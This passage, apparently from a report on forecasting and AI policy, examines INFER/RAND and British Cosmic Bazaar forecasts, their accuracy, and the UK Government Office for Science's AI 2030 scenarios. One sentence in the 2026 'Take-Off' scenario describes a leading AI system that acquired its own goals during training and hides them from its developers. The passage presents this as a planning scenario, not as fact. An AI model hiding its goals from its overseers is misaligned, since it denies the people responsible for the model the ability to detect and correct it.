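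INFER's practical solution was a heatmap, introduced in a November 2023 report on Iran's nuclear programme. According to INFER's *Looking back* (2023), the heatmap showed in which direction each forecast was pushing the broader issue. This helps an analyst see at a glance whether the signs mostly point one way, but the analyst still has to judge whether, for example, a rise in patents makes up for a loss of talent.

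The choice of metrics matters at least as much. Counts of papers, patents and skills are easy to look up but change slowly. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after INFER posed its questions, changed most people's view of who was ahead but would hardly have affected these counts.

### AI and disinformation: the crowd and a Pentagon seminar

INFER's clearest attempt to put AI forecasts in front of officials came in June 2023 at the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar series on influence operations that ARLIS runs for the Pentagon's policy office. Attendees included defence delegations, executives and policymakers from allied countries. INFER supplied six questions for a planned talk on AI's effect on disinformation. Public forecasters answered on the platform, some several weeks ahead, and seminar participants answered a survey a few days before the event.

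Frick (2023), in *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials*, reports that INFER's forecasters gave lower probabilities than the seminar's participants on all six questions. The participants gave a 54% chance that more governments would ban OpenAI's models, while INFER's forecasters gave 36%. For technology platforms adopting digital provenance tools, which record where an image came from, the figures were 42% and 29%. INFER's forecasters expected both the harms and the defences to arrive more slowly, giving lower probabilities to an influence campaign using a language model and to publishers adopting the technology that might help against one.

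Frick suggests that the platform's forecasters had learned that major changes are rare. That is plausible, since many regular forecasters have seen how seldom things happen before a deadline. However, the seminar's participants were not a panel of AI specialists and were not chosen for their forecasting records. They also answered only once, while people on the platform could read each other's arguments and revise their forecasts. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in procedure.

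Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the crowd's and the participants' forecasts after the questions resolved. Frick's article appeared in July 2023, and at least one of the six questions ran until June 2024. If no further ban came, the crowd did better on that question, with a Brier score of 0.13 against the participants' 0.29. If one did come, the participants did better, with 0.21 against the crowd's 0.41. Sending the result back to the officials in the room would have helped them judge whose forecasts to trust next time.

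The platform's forecasters and the seminar's participants both mentioned privacy as a reason for bans and slow policymaking as a reason against them. The seminar's participants also mentioned fear of job losses, which the forecasters did not emphasize. Frick presents such differences as material for analysts. INFER's staff had already said that officials valued the written reasons at least as much as the numbers.

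In the same year, INFER ran a challenge on the future of generative AI, which ended with a meeting between some of its forecasters and forecasters from Google. That year it also shared questions on AI and other subjects with Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting platform.

### Chinese lithography

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. American export controls target them because China cannot make advanced AI chips in large numbers without good ones. Ying Yi Dang, a technology policy fellow at RAND, wanted to know which paths China might take under those controls. In October 2024, she and the platform's staff asked the crowd whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines fit for high-volume manufacturing before 1 January 2026. They also asked the same about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced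 kind, with a cutoff of 1 January 2030. Dang told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that her team would compare the crowd with RAND's own analysts and use the results to help shape policy proposals.

The resolution criteria for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) required a machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. That is about half the speed of the newest model from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. Prototypes and research machines did not count. The crowd's final forecast was 37%.

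RAND chose not to score either question because the people who wanted the forecasts were interested in a longer time horizon. It also stopped taking forecasts on 30 November 2024, thirteen months before the DUV deadline. The forecasters had no scoring incentive to be accurate and could not update their forecasts after that date. Their 37% forecast is therefore less trustworthy than a forecast on an ordinary question on the platform.

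The answer to the DUV question was almost certainly no. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines for the first time. RANE's *China Mass Production of Immersion DUV Lithography Machines Begins* (2026) adds that Chinese manufacturers planned to ship about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. By September, UBS analysts still expected high-volume production to be two to five years away, according to TrendForce (2026).

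The crowd was right to put the probability below half, but 37% looks high in retrospect, and there were reasons to think so beforehand. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history as a base rate. In one calculation, its researchers matched a Chinese prototype from 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight to eleven years to reach a machine, and then commercial production, at the 7-nanometre level needed for advanced chips, which points to 2033 to 2036 for China. They concluded that any forecast of a date in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

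The comparison is not quite fair to the crowd, because the milestones differ. The AI Futures researchers asked when Chinese machines would make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale. RAND's question depended on the machine's speed, so a fast machine that made coarser chips would have counted. The AI Futures researchers call RAND's forecasts useful but say they are sensitive to wording and lack detailed reasoning and supporting data. An official who read "37%" without the criteria could easily have taken it as the chance that export controls would fail within a year.

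RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the crowd with a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, published under the same title (2026), the two groups named similar factors and the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. The accuracy result can rest only on the DUV question, because the EUV question has more than three years to run, and a single question cannot show which method is better. The report is dated May 2026, four months after the DUV deadline, so anyone who first saw the DUV forecast there could no longer use it.

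### How accurate was the platform?

The platform's operators ranked people by relative Brier score, which is a forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's on the same questions. A forecaster who scores 0.10 where the crowd scores 0.16 has a relative score of −0.06, and the negative number means that she beat the crowd. A plain score of 0.10 is poor on a question that everyone found easy and excellent on a hard one. The adjustment makes sense on a platform where people choose their own questions, because forecasters could otherwise raise their rank by answering only easy ones.

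Rankings based on relative scores can still be misleading. The leaderboard on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* page seems to add up each person's relative scores instead of averaging them, judging by a copy from about three months before the topic closed in January 2025. The leader had −0.93 over 21 questions, or about −0.04 per question, a respectable and fairly steady lead. Third place went to someone with −0.76 on a single question, far ahead of a forecaster with −0.39 over 19 questions. Twelve of the top 20 had answered only one question, so most of the people on the list ranked there because of one bold forecast that proved right.

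The same difficulty affects the comparison between the crowd and the platform's paid Pro forecasters, whom the staff selected for their performance and contributions. INFER had 86 Pros in 2022. It reported their relative score as −0.779 and called them significantly more accurate than the site average. If that score is a running total, their lead was small. They had forecast on 233 questions, and if 100 of those had resolved by then, they led by less than 0.01 per question. They had also made nearly 20,000 of the site's roughly 33,000 forecasts that year. If the site average included their forecasts, INFER was largely comparing the Pros with themselves.

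RAND cut the group to 50. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that the Pros consistently beat the crowd throughout the year, and describes the score it charts as cumulative. This agrees with the IARPA tournament, where people with good records mostly kept their lead, and it is a reason for a sponsor to pay selected forecasters. A relative score does not show how good the crowd was, however, since a forecaster can beat a bad crowd.

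The platform as a whole recorded 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions in 2024, about 260 per question. That was probably a decline from 2023. INFER reported 30% more forecasts that year than in 2022, which implies a total of roughly 43,000.

For questions related to AI, the operators published few probabilities alongside outcomes. Treating each as a simple yes/no question and scoring it from 0 to 1 gives the following:

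| Question | Crowd's forecast | What happened | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese imports of chip-making equipment below $20 billion | 7% | No | 0.005 |
| Japan joins US chip controls on China by 31 March 2023 | Over 90% on 30 January | Yes, on 31 March | Under 0.01 |
| More governments ban OpenAI's models | 36% | Not published with the forecast | |
| Technology platforms adopt digital provenance tools | 29% | Not published with the forecast | |
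| China produces high-volume immersion DUV machines before 2026 | 37% | Almost certainly no | 0.14 |

The forecast about Japan, the one INFER's staff advertised, correctly predicted, two months ahead, a decision that mattered a great deal to American policy on AI chips. But Tolchard does not give the crowd's forecast from before 30 January, so it is hard to tell whether the crowd anticipated the decision or had read about it in the news. Japan also acted on the last day that counted. If it had adopted the same policy a day later, the forecast would have scored above 0.81 and been one of the platform's worst results instead of one of its best.

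Tolchard's other example, the Brothers of Italy winning the most seats in the 2022 election, was also a success. INFER did write about failures, including in an August 2022 post about why the crowd had given only a 30% chance to a monkeypox outcome that then occurred. A few chosen examples cannot show whether the crowd was well calibrated. The archive shows how the crowd's forecast changed on each of 298 scored questions, so a researcher could calculate ordinary Brier scores for the AI questions among them. RAND does not appear to have published these scores.

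### Whether officials used the forecasts

Nearly all the evidence that the platform influenced government comes from the people who ran it. RAND's review of 2024 mentions work with RAND research teams and "their U.S. government stakeholders". It also says that the platform helped one government stakeholder collect forecasts on a range of security issues, including China's AI technology. The review does not name the stakeholder or any decision that the forecasts influenced. RAND (2025) described the programme as refining the crowd's forecasts to inform policy decisions, which is a statement of purpose rather than evidence of influence.

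Officials requested forecasts, if the operators' repeated accounts of working with them are right. But a private foundation provided INFER's seed funding, according to the grant record, so an agency's request did not necessarily mean that it valued the forecasts enough to pay for them. Forecasts also reached officials. The best-documented case is the Phoenix Challenge, which has a date, a place, a Pentagon office behind the event and a written report. But ARLIS ran both the seminar and the platform, so it was partly supplying forecasts to its own event.

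No official document appears to cite one of the platform's AI forecasts, and no named agency appears to have said publicly that it used one. The forecasts may still have had some effect, but no outside source confirms that they directly supported policy and resource decisions, as Russell promised. The outsiders known to have worked with the forecasts were researchers, such as those at the AI Futures Project.

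RAND announced plans to expand its forecasting work in 2025 by doing more with its research teams and government sponsors, including questions on pandemics and engineered pathogens. It held a small tournament, probably in 2025, and its *Forecasting Best Practices* reports advice to colleagues from two RAND staff members who stood out in it. In May 2026 it published the lithography comparison and *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a paper on how intelligence analysts could use forecasting methods. There is little sign of new AI forecasts from the crowd in those two years.

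The archive gives no closing date or reason for the closure. It lists seven seasons, which would fit one per year from 2020 to 2026. RAND kept the accuracy tables and the history of the scored questions. The archive's list of what RAND preserved does not include the 183,752 rationales that forecasters wrote, which INFER's staff said officials valued at least as much as the numerical forecasts.

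## Cosmic Bazaar and bought-in forecasting in the British government

The British government opened a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, two months before Foretell. Officials use its website to give probabilities for world events and see how their accuracy ranks against other users'. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the platform's first year.

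The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) runs Cosmic Bazaar. PHIA, which is both a post and a small team, trains the government's roughly 1,700 intelligence analysts and sets their professional standards. It belongs to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister, the National Security Council and senior policymakers. Cosmic Bazaar is therefore close to the people who write Britain's most important assessments, an advantage the American market had only while the National Intelligence Council looked after it.

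Some people around the government were already keen on forecasting. Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, endorsed Tetlock's book and hired a superforecaster to work in Downing Street, The Economist reported. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a Cabinet Office unit, had run a trial in 2019 in which 81 people, whom it described as officials, estimated the probability of near-future events. Some were much more accurate than others, although two of the five best worked for the company. The company also surveyed more than 500 policymakers and found signs of overconfidence in over two-thirds. It then asked departments for practical questions, such as when an important IT upgrade would work or how many staff would leave a stretched team. The published examples of Cosmic Bazaar's early questions are instead about Taiwan, Arctic sea ice and Covid-19.

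### How the tournament works

Cosmic Bazaar had about 30 to 40 questions open at any time in 2021. Taking part is voluntary and the prizes are virtual badges and branded notebooks. Its designers made different choices from those behind the American market:

| | US analysts' market | Cosmic Bazaar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could take part | Government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance | Officials across government, with or without access to secrets, and some from allied countries |
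| Network | Classified | Unclassified |
| Format | Prediction market | Prediction poll |
| Recorded use | About 190,000 forecasts in ten years | About 19,000 forecasts in the first 19 months |

Forecasters on Cosmic Bazaar may use only publicly available information. This lets people without clearance join and lets participants log in from home or abroad, which helps to solve the shortage of participants that *Keeping Score* identified in classified markets. It also means that a Cosmic Bazaar forecast is not the government's best estimate, since it leaves out what the intelligence agencies know from secret sources. An analyst can add that knowledge afterwards but may count the same evidence twice, because some of the forecasters will have read the same secret reports and cannot forget them.

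Users of Cosmic Bazaar forecast anonymously, so a junior data scientist can challenge an ambassador's reasoning without either knowing the other's rank. Users vote for the comments they find most useful, and outside experts give seminars on the questions. But anonymity makes the forecasts harder to explain to the people who receive them. When Perry World House interviewed American policy experts and former analysts about crowd forecasts, one interviewee wanted to know who had answered, why they had been selected and who had written the question. PHIA could tell readers which departments took part in a forecast without naming anyone, but there is no public evidence of whether it does.

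There is also no published account of who writes the questions. British officials told The Economist that one purpose was to find blind spots, because Covid-19 was taking up so much attention that slower or more distant problems went unnoticed. They gave the example of an October 2020 question on Cosmic Bazaar about Mozambique. The answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought. Others in government then looked more closely, and the higher risk proved real.

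For vague questions, such as whether China will become more aggressive, Steven Rieber of IARPA suggested using conditional probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance that China is becoming more aggressive at 40%. Forecasters put the chance that China will seize an island in the South China Sea by a certain date at 15% if it is becoming more aggressive and 3% if it is not. If China seizes the island by then, the analyst should raise her estimate to 77%, which is (0.4 × 0.15) / (0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.03). If it does not, she should lower her estimate only to 37%. A single question changes the estimate little if the event does not happen, so Rieber's method uses a cluster of them.

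The method's weakness is that nobody will ever announce whether China was "becoming more aggressive". The forecast about the island can be checked, but nobody can separately score the 15% and the 3%, which determine how far the analyst should change her mind. A cluster of questions about whether a country was "winning" in AI would have the same weakness.

### How big it became and how accurate it is

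Officials had made 19,000 forecasts by November 2021, according to Perry World House. That implies about 9,000 in the seven months after The Economist's count, or roughly 1,300 a month, compared with about 800 a month in the first year. INFER (2023) reported 2,000 forecasters in February 2023. It also repeated the figure of 41 departments, but that may have come from The Economist's article, so it is weak evidence that the platform had stopped spreading to new parts of government. There appears to be no public total for forecasts after 2021.

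About 200 people forecast regularly on Cosmic Bazaar in 2021, or 15% of those who had taken part. That is still a respectable number by the standards of the IARPA tournament.

Nobody outside government can check how accurate Cosmic Bazaar is. Charlie Edwards, who trained British intelligence analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so competitors were "incredibly accurate", but he gave no scores. He was also speaking after only one year, and the fair test is whether the same people do well the next year. PHIA would need to run that test itself, since it hoped to identify reliable forecasters who could help in a crisis. A former British intelligence officer wrote in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* that the results were not public and that it was probably too early to assess the platform's impact.

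Perry World House was more enthusiastic, and in 2022 it recommended Cosmic Bazaar to the United States as a model. It wrote that the platform showed how accurate such predictions tend to be, but gave no accuracy figures. Its evidence of success was mainly the number and variety of people who took part. It also argued that a crowd drawn from so many departments must be cognitively diverse, which is likely to improve accuracy, but acknowledged that there was no public information about users' backgrounds. American interviewees gave an average probability of 74% that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years, and Perry World House thought Cosmic Bazaar's perceived success was part of the reason.

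Other European governments also tried forecasting tournaments. The American company Cultivate Labs, which wrote the software for Cosmic Bazaar, said in 2021 that the Czech Republic was using its platform for public tournaments involving several agencies. The consultancy Sibylink had run tournaments for the Dutch government and for the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe. None of these tournaments is known to have been about AI.

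### The joint questions with INFER

In February 2023, INFER and PHIA announced that they would post identical questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet on both of their sites. They planned to compare the two crowds' forecasts and look for trends, disagreements and early warnings.

Cosmic Bazaar and INFER ran polls on software from the same company, and forecasters on both sites had to work from public information. The main difference was that INFER was open to the public, while Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters were largely officials. A consistent gap between the two sites would have been some evidence on whether working in government makes people better or worse at forecasting technology.

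PHIA appears never to have published Cosmic Bazaar's answers to any of the joint questions, and neither organisation seems to have published the comparison. INFER's half of the experiment is public, and its best-documented questions are about biofuels.

One of these questions was what share of Britain's road fuel would come from biofuels in 2023. The share had fallen from 5.7% in 2020 to 4.9% in 2021. In INFER's *What percentage of the UK's consumption of transport fuels will come from* (2023), 91 people made 716 forecasts, and the crowd finished with a 98% probability on "6% or more". The actual share was 7.5%. The crowd had settled on the right answer within four days of the question opening, probably more by reading the latest data than by predicting. The question linked to the government spreadsheet that would decide it, and that spreadsheet already had quarterly figures for much of 2022.

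The other question, INFER's *When will ExxonMobil next positively mention algae-based biofuels* (2022), was about the company's quarterly earnings releases, where it had last mentioned algae in early 2018. The crowd's final forecast was a 100% chance of no positive mention before 2024, and there was none.

This question had opened on INFER in August 2022, six months before the collaboration was announced. If British officials started later, comparing average scores directly would have been unfair to INFER, whose crowd took 35 of the question's 501 days to favour the right answer. If INFER's crowd gave that answer 40% for those 35 days and 95% from then on, its average daily Brier score would be 0.027, treating the question as a simple yes or no. A British crowd that joined in February 2023 and said 95% every day would score 0.0025. INFER's score would be about eleven times worse, even though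 the two crowds gave the same forecast on every day when both were forecasting. A fair comparison would have used only those days.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative records a joint AI question on whether any country would ban OpenAI's models, or take regulatory action that "ultimately" blocked access to them, between 1 June and 31 October 2023. "Ultimately" covered cases like Italy's, where the data protection authority had ordered OpenAI that spring to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI itself then cut off access to ChatGPT. Italy's own block did not count because access was back by the end of April. No similar block became widely known over the next few months, so the answer was probably no.

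INFER also asked the Pentagon seminar in June 2023 about bans on OpenAI's models, and this may well have been the same question. If so, INFER's forecast was the 36% it reported to the seminar. The British officials' forecast remains unknown. It would have been useful because Britain was then working out how to regulate AI, and the officials might have had a better sense of how regulators behave.

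Even full publication could not have settled which crowd was more accurate, because six questions are far too few to separate two good crowds by their scores. INFER's leaderboard for the collaboration shows that its most active members answered only that many. The leader's relative Brier score was −0.15, a lead of only 0.025 per question if the figure is a total, as it seems to be elsewhere on the site. The crowd was nearly certain and right, which left little room to beat it. The collaboration could still have been useful to analysts if it had shown where the crowds disagreed and what reasons each gave.

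### Who receives the forecasts

The clearest public evidence that Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts reached British policymakers is a sentence in The Economist in 2021 reporting that its insights were "trickling into policy teams" working on Covid-19 and counter-terrorism. That puts the platform at the second level of uptake, delivery to officials, though the evidence is a news report rather than a dated briefing. The Mozambique case goes slightly further because the forecasts prompted people to examine a risk they had neglected. That still falls short of a policy decision, and nobody has said publicly what the government did differently afterwards.

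It is harder to tell whether the forecasts enter formal intelligence assessments. The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes these assessments, and the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials from across government, reviews and endorses them. Most are secret, so the lack of any known citation of the forecasts is weak evidence that none exists. There seems to be no British counterpart to Samotin and colleagues' interviews with American insiders.

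A forecast that did get into an assessment would probably lose some precision. British analysts express likelihood with the PHIA Yardstick, which matches phrases to probability ranges. "Likely" covers roughly 55% to 75%, so a crowd forecast that rose from 56% to 74% over a month would be called "likely" throughout. The American range for "likely" is wider, at 55% to 80%. Perry World House's interviewees mostly preferred percentages, and one suggested rounding them to the nearest five to avoid exaggerating their precision. An analyst could quote the crowd's number alongside the usual phrase.

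It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running in 2026. In January 2026, the Joint Intelligence Organisation still listed "crowd forecasting initiatives" among the projects it leads across government, but did not name them. The last dated public record of activity under the platform's own name is the INFER collaboration, which closed on 1 January 2024. The platform may well have continued since then, as an internal tool needs little publicity.

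### Forecasts from outside suppliers

Departments can also buy forecasts. Good Judgment Inc offers its services to the British government in partnership with ForgeFront, a consultancy, and through the government's procurement framework for futures work (studies of long-term trends and possible developments). Such frameworks generally let departments buy from approved suppliers without running a full tender each time, but a supplier's inclusion in one does not mean that any department has bought from it.

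*Good Judgment's 2024 in Review*, as copied on Longterm Wiki, says the company's British business "continued to grow" in 2024 but gives no figures. Its only specific example is a November 2024 briefing at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, where the company's chief executive, Warren Hatch, spoke by video link about how superforecasting could support the UK's Biological Security Strategy. The talk doesn't show that officials received a forecast. The review's account of that year's British work mentions no contract or forecast on AI.

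Such a contract could exist without attracting notice, because clients and subscribers put 151 questions to the company's superforecasters on a private platform in 2024, and a department's questions could have been among them. The record that the company advertised for that year would also be of little help to a buyer interested in AI. Its superforecasters beat the futures markets by 22% in predicting the US Federal Reserve's decisions, but those decisions come every few weeks and follow a great deal of public data, while forecasts about AI in 2030 have neither advantage.

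Buying forecasts makes most sense when a department needs answers from people with long public track records. Cosmic Bazaar is cheaper to consult once it exists, and it keeps sensitive questions inside government, as Nikolopoulos's proposal for in-house contests would. A department could put the same AI question to Cosmic Bazaar and to outside forecasters, then publish their answers along with the outcome. No department appears to have done so, and the British government's main published work on the future of AI consists of scenarios from the Government Office for Science.

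## The UK Government Office for Science and its AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science advises British ministers on science and runs the government's main foresight programme. In 2023 it wrote five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030, to inform the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. It published a new set in June 2026. Neither set gives probabilities. Officials use a scenario by imagining that it has come true and asking whether their plans would still work.

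The Government Office for Science published short versions of the first five scenarios in October 2023 in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), a paper on the most capable general-purpose models. It last updated that paper in April 2025. The office's full account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, but the office released it in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the two papers. The office admitted that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have missed some evidence.

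### How 32 futures became five

The method combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, a technique for problems that have many parts and are hard to quantify. Analysts list the possible outcomes for each part and then work out which could exist together.

The office began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether open-source models would keep up with commercial ones. Its staff grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", meaning very important factors whose outcomes were uncertain. These were the capability of AI systems, who owns and can access them, their safety, how much people use them, and the geopolitical context.

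For each critical uncertainty, the staff described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually, responds only to requests and works under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself. The office called this either/or treatment unrealistic, but limiting each of the five uncertainties to two outcomes kept the number of possible futures manageable, at 32.

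The staff then tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Experts thought, for example, that high capability fitted best with tight control by large companies, because it would probably take a great deal of data and computing power. Five uncertainties make ten pairs, each with four possible combinations of outcomes, so there were 40 combinations to judge. If experts decided that low safety could not go with heavy use, that would remove eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways.

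This process left 13 futures. Experts could have reached that number by rejecting as few as four pairs of outcomes, provided each rejected pair shared an outcome with the next. The office's methods chapter does not list the rejected pairs, so readers cannot tell how many judgements the shortlist depended on or whether another group would have made the same ones.

Finally, experts voted on which of the 13 to keep. The office wanted a set that was "sufficiently diverse and interesting", so an unlikely future that raised hard questions could beat a likely but dull one. The winners were:

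- Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which powerful open-source systems cause accidents and enable attacks
- AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which capable but narrow systems owned by big companies put people out of work
- AI "Wild West", in which many groups run moderately capable systems and criminals get tools made for them
- Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, in which a system spreads through the economy and may be too general for anyone to test fully
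- AI Disappoints, in which progress is slower than investors had hoped

None of the five scenarios is a good future. The office left out new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require such action. The office identified steps that would help in all five, including reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely and working more closely with other countries.

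The 2023 scenarios also came with "wildcards", which the office judged possible but not likely by 2030, without giving numerical probabilities. One was an AI system that improves itself until it surpasses all humans at every task.

### The 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The office rewrote the evidence from its 2023 scenarios and kept most of the framework. The main change is a sixth critical uncertainty, labour displacement. The 2023 set treated jobs as part of how widely people use AI, but the two can change separately, since a company might give every employee an AI assistant without dismissing anyone.

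Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the office describes the elimination and the vote only for the original set. Four of the five new scenarios revise old ones. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
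| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI much more capable than in 2026. The scenarios follow three capability trajectories, which the office calls a slowdown, a continuation and a take-off.

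Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume the slowdown. In both, AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at work whose results are easy to check, but people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended problems. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current model designs. Businesses give AI little autonomy, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, a conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly catch up with the best commercial ones. Cheap AI benefits businesses, but also criminals and hostile states.

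The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both assume that AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of a remote worker's job. They differ mainly in what happens to workers. In Augmented Growth, the law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, unemployment stays stable, and the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones. Two American companies supply the leading systems, so much of the profit leaves Britain.

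Take-Off is the only scenario to assume the third trajectory. In it, AI largely automates its own research and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired its own goals during training and hides them from its developers, who dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China.

Despite its name, the "continuation" trajectory could be a slowdown, judging by the measure the office uses to show how quickly AI is improving. That measure comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of software tasks AI models can complete about half the time. This length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. An annex to the report gives a slower estimate from Kwa and colleagues, a doubling about every seven months. Even at that rate, the length would reach a month of full-time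 work by the spring of 2028, whereas in the continuation trajectory AI does tasks of "a month or longer" by 2030.

The office says that METR's tests do not cover messier work and that it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a business. These are good reasons to expect slower progress in ordinary jobs than in METR's tests, but an official could still take "continuation" to mean that the scenario follows current trends.

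The changes since 2023 also show how quickly a range of plausible futures can become outdated. In 2023 the low end of the capability scale was a system that only responded to requests. By 2026 the office was describing AI systems as increasingly autonomous agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the low end for 2030 was already implausible. It renamed AI Disappoints as Slow Burn, partly because AI was now "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Recursive self-improvement, which was part of a wildcard in 2023, now drives one of the five main scenarios. The office had evidently changed its view of what was likely, but because it gave no probabilities, nobody can measure the change or score the earlier view.

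### The forecasts that the office cites

In its 2023 paper on future risks, the Government Office for Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It argued that forecasts depend on assumptions, draw on narrow pools of expertise and often over- or underestimate technological progress. They might also miss what happens when people combine several AI systems, or how laws and public attitudes affect the use of AI.

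Some of these objections apply more to extending a trend line than to asking people for probabilities. Forecasters can consider the effect of a new law, for example, which is missing from a simple projection of computing power. Narrow expertise is a fair criticism of some expert panels but a weaker one of open platforms. Forecasters and scenario writers both misjudge technology, but people can at least measure the error in a numerical forecast.

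The paper also criticised surveys of AI experts, which go back to the early 1970s, because they use different questions and definitions, and some have small samples or attract people who already hold strong views. The office nevertheless reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and that some public surveys and prediction platforms gave much earlier dates for AGI. The main text does not name the platforms, though Metaculus is the obvious candidate. The experts the office consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never.

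The office used these forecasts as evidence that experts disagreed, and then presented its scenarios. It did not try to combine the forecasts or work out which sources had been more accurate. Forecasts of AGI had reached the third level on the scale of uptake, citation in an official document, but the office cited them as a reason not to rely on forecasts.

The 2026 report cites many numbers but no probabilities from forecasters. Its text and reference list do not mention Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute or superforecasters. For future trends it relies mainly on METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power, data and money used in AI. It also cites statements by AI companies, including Sam Altman's prediction that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

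At least one of the extrapolations seems to be wrong. The office writes that the performance of leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020, and that "in line with this trend" clusters could be up to 20 times more powerful by 2028 than today's. At that rate, performance would double three times between the report's publication in June 2026 and the end of 2028, making clusters 8 times more powerful. A 20-fold increase would take about 43 months. The estimate may have been right when it was first made, if it was measured from an earlier date. The mistake does not affect the scenarios much, but forecasters whose accuracy was being scored would have had a reason to check the figure.

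The 2026 report also contains forecasts in words. The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of each scenario is outside the report's scope, but it lists among its key findings that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. If the office uses "likely" as British intelligence analysts do, the first finding has a probability of about 55% to 75%, which seems low for something already happening. The second finding conflicts with the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The office therefore implies that this scenario is less likely than the others, although it tells readers not to treat the findings as predictions.

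### Scenarios and probabilities

The office bases its defence of scenarios on deep uncertainty, in which people do not know the range of possible outcomes, let alone the chance of each. It distinguishes this from risk, and says that uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". A minister planning for AI in 2030 faces deep uncertainty, unlike a roulette player, who knows the possible outcomes and their odds.

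There is a good case for not giving the five scenarios probabilities. They overlap, and the office expects the real future to contain parts of several, so the probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. Each scenario also combines many details, which makes it improbable as a whole. If each of the six main features of Take-Off had a 50% chance even when all the previous ones had come true, the chance of getting all six would be 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. An official who saw that number might ignore the scenario, although a world with four of the six features could be nearly as dangerous.

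The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new. Forecasters could give probabilities conditional on that assumption, but those forecasts would be void once the government acted. The office said in 2023 that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030.

But officials who use the scenarios still have to judge how likely they are. Suppose a department can spend £100 million now on a safeguard that would save £2 billion in a world like Take-Off and nothing in any other. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of such a world is above 5%, so buying it or declining it implies a judgement about that chance, even if officials never discuss it. Stress testing can show that the department's plans would fail in such a world, but the decision depends on whether officials think the chance is closer to 1% or 20%.

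The claim that more data cannot reduce the uncertainty is too strong, since the office asks policymakers to work out what they would need to measure to know which future they were heading towards. Philip Tetlock and other forecasting researchers argue that officials can use forecasts for this by keeping the scenarios and pairing them with questions that can be scored. Foretell did this in 2020 when it linked its scenarios for technology and security to published statistics.

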